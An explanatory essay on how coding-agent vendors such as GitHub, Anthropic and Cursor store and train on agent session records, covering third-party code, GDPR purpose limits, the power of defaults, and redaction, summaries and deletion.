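Anthropic gives users more control than GitHub over sessions it has already collected. If a user switches training off, Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* not to use their earlier sessions in future training. Those sessions remain in training runs already in progress and in finished models.

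Switching off Privacy Mode in Cursor lets the company store prompts, code and editor actions and train on them. Even with the mode on, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that a model provider may store a conversation that triggers its abuse detectors. Cursor's *Privacy and data* adds that the agreements requiring providers to keep no data don't cover people who use their own account with a provider, or certain models that an administrator has to approve.

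### Code and data that belong to somebody else

Most of the record of a chat is text the user typed or pasted, whereas an agent collects much of its material itself. A user might type ten words, and the agent might then open thirty files, run a program and read its output.

Suppose a freelance programmer with a Copilot Pro plan is repairing a clinic's booking system and asks the agent why reminders go out twice. The agent opens a configuration file that contains the database password, then a test file that contains real patients' names and appointments. The freelancer's account setting determines whether GitHub can train on all of this, even though the clinic owns the code, the password gives access to the clinic's systems, and the appointments concern people who have never heard of Copilot.

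Under GitHub's terms, users keep ownership of their content and grant GitHub a licence to use it. But the freelancer can't license the clinic's code unless their contract allows it, and they can't agree to anything on a patient's behalf. If the clinic objects, the freelancer may be the one in breach of contract.

GitHub has tried to limit this problem by leaving out sessions from enterprise-owned repositories. Its FAQ says that it also excludes anyone whose account is a member of a paying organisation or an outside collaborator with one. These exclusions should protect many employers, but they wouldn't protect a clinic that doesn't pay GitHub. Copilot can also work on files that aren't connected to any repository, and GitHub may have no way to tell who owns those files.

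Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) bars people from using personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have disabled training and obtained written approval. The rule depends on each programmer remembering which plan they are signed in to.

It would be better to let the owner of the code decide. Claude Code already has a rule like this for monitoring. According to Anthropic, a project's settings file can't turn on the export of records, but it can usually turn it off. A similar rule for training would let the clinic put a file in its project that blocked training, whatever the freelancer's account allowed. GitHub already has part of what this would require. GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) reports that administrators have been able to stop Copilot's app and command-line agent from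 using chosen files since September. But the feature is only for Business and Enterprise customers, whose sessions GitHub already doesn't train on.

### When a debugging record becomes training data

Under the GDPR, a company that collected personal data for one purpose can't freely use it for another. Unless the person consents or a law provides for the new use, the company has to consider whether that use is compatible with the original purpose. The factors include how closely the two purposes are linked, how the company got the data, how sensitive it is, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist.

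Suppose the kitchen shop switched on content capture to find out why its agent refunded order 4471. The customer wrote in to get their money back and would probably expect staff to read the message if the refund went wrong. Using the trace to repair `find_orders` serves the purpose the shop recorded it for. Turning the case into a test that runs before each update goes slightly beyond that purpose but is easy to defend.

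Training a model on the trace is a bigger step, especially if the agent's vendor wants to rent that model to other shops. The customer has no relationship with the vendor and gains almost nothing from the training. If the customer objects, the trace can be deleted, but nobody can reliably remove one message from a model's weights. The vendor probably handled the trace on the shop's behalf, so it would need the shop's permission to train on it and would become responsible under the GDPR for its own use of the data.

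Often the vendor doesn't need the original message. An engineer who understands the fault can write a new example, with an invented customer who bought a toaster in March and another in May, and train the model on that. This takes more work per example and only covers faults that somebody has diagnosed.

Anthropic has widened what it may do with bug reports. When a Claude Code user sends a session with the `/bug` command, Anthropic receives the whole conversation, including code. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Data usage* promised to store feedback transcripts for only 30 days and not to train generative models on them. By September, Anthropic's *Data policies* set the storage period for `/bug` transcripts at five years. The policy now allows Anthropic to use the feedback "to improve our products and services". It no longer includes the promise not to train on bug reports, though that doesn't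 establish that Anthropic does so. The users who sent Cherny their sessions in spring 2026 wanted a fault diagnosed, and Anthropic may keep those sessions until 2031.

GitHub disclosed the change of purpose by adding training to the purposes listed in its privacy statement. For users in Europe and the UK, it named "legitimate interest" as its legal basis. A company can rely on this basis without consent if it has a real interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the person's rights don't outweigh it. Ho (2026), a critical blogger, argues that GitHub would struggle to pass this test because asking people to opt in would be less intrusive.

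Ho's argument isn't decisive, because a less intrusive method counts against GitHub only if it would serve the purpose about as well, and GitHub could answer that few people would opt in. The EU's data protection authorities accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model in some circumstances. Training on data about the clinic's patients is harder for GitHub to justify. The patients also have a right to object, but they have no Copilot account in which to change the setting and no way of knowing that the freelancer's agent opened the file.

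### How much a default decides

Suppose a million people use a coding agent and 5% of them change the training setting, whatever its default. The company gets sessions from 950,000 people if training is on by default, and from 50,000 if it is off. Neither number measures how many users want to take part. Most Claude Code users likewise kept the default effort setting, even after Anthropic added notices about it.

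Defaults also affect companies that have chosen their settings carefully. Claude Code can send records to a customer's own monitoring system. By default, it records the length of a prompt but not its text, and an administrator can turn on logging of prompts, tool arguments and tool results separately. In June 2026, version 2.1.193 added a setting for logging the text of the model's answers, which followed the prompt setting unless someone set it separately. Companies that already logged prompts therefore began to receive answers as soon as they upgraded. Anthropic's release note explained this and how to prevent it.

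The answers go only to the customer's system, not to Anthropic, so this had nothing to do with training. Anthropic may also have assumed that a system approved for prompts could hold answers, but an answer can contain things no user typed. If a developer asks why the test server won't connect, the agent might quote the line of the configuration file that contains the password. Everyone with access to the monitoring system could then read the password, though nobody at the company had decided to store it there.

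It would have been safer to leave the new switch off by default. Some companies would have missed a few weeks of answers they wanted, but that is a smaller problem than having to find and change exposed passwords.

Anthropic has made another default safer. Current versions of its desktop app leave the text of sessions with Cowork, an agent for office work, out of exported records unless an administrator asks for it. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* warns that some older versions export the text when nobody has set a policy. Two computers in the same office with no policy can therefore export different things until the one with the older version is updated.

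### The case for pooling sessions

GitHub is probably right that models improve when trained on real work. Cursor found that simulated programmers are poor substitutes for real ones. Sessions also record mistakes and corrections, including the suggestions programmers rejected, while public code shows only the finished program.

Pooling customers' sessions helps most with uncommon tools. If one user in 10,000 works with an old accounting language, a company with sessions from 50,000 people has data from five of them, while a company with sessions from 950,000 has data from 95. Five people's habits are a poor basis for training, so the larger pool could make the agent noticeably better for everyone who uses that language.

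People who share no data also benefit from the improved models, so each user has some reason to opt out, although all of them might be worse off if everybody did. This is a reasonable argument for including users by default, but it is harder to defend when GitHub exempts its business customers, who will get the improved models without contributing to them. The exemption also skews the data towards students, hobbyists and freelancers, so the models will be trained less on the large private codebases where companies most want help.

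GitHub could offer a discount to people who opt in. Fewer people would take part than under the present default, and they might not be typical users, but GitHub could show that each of them had chosen to. It would still need a rule for code they don't own.

### Redaction, summaries, references and deletion

A company can reduce the risk by changing what it keeps. Each method protects against a different risk but makes the record less useful to some of the people who want it.

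Redaction removes sensitive details before anyone reads or trains on the text. GitHub says it uses filters for this. Filters work well on details with a fixed form, such as many access keys, but they don't catch everything. If 2% of a million sessions contain a password and the filter catches 99% of them, 200 sessions with passwords are left. Redaction can also fail when the same text is stored in more than one place. Claude Code's export puts the same prompt in two fields, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, so a company that masks only the first still stores the whole prompt.

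Redaction can also hide an agent's mistake. If a filter replaces every order number in the refund run with "[NUMBER]", 4417 and 4471 look identical, and nobody can tell that the agent refunded the wrong order. Always replacing the same number with the same label, such as "order A" or "order B", keeps the mistake visible. However, somebody could then link the remaining details of one person's record and more easily work out who they are.

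Another method lets people read only summaries of many sessions. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a tool in which Claude reads a sample of conversations, answers fixed questions about each, and groups similar answers. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or users, and researchers receive only descriptions and counts of the remaining groups. In a pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, each team got results from about 250,000 conversations without reading any of them. Specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project.

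This protects users from the people who read the results, but Anthropic's servers still have to hold the full conversations. Summaries can show a manager what people use an agent for, or that complaints about refunds have doubled. They are nearly useless for finding the step where one refund went wrong or for settling a customer's dispute, and they contain too little of the original sessions to train on directly.

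Anthropic warns that if Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong even in a good one, unless the question allows the answer "nothing notable". Anthropic removed one set of results from Oxford's data because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions.

Storing the text separately and keeping only references to it in the record, as OpenTelemetry recommends for sensitive data, preserves far more. Claude Code can do this by writing full requests and responses to files in a separate folder. This weakens few uses of the record, but anyone with access to the folder, including a training team, still gets everything.

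Deleting records early limits what can leak and how a company might later use them. But it makes slow investigations harder, and a company with a legal duty to keep logs may not be allowed to do it. Companies also need to check that records are deleted on time. Claude Code deletes old session files only when somebody starts the program, so a laptop left unused for a year keeps its files all that time. If a company trains a model on a session in the first week and deletes the log after 30 days, the model keeps whatever it learned.
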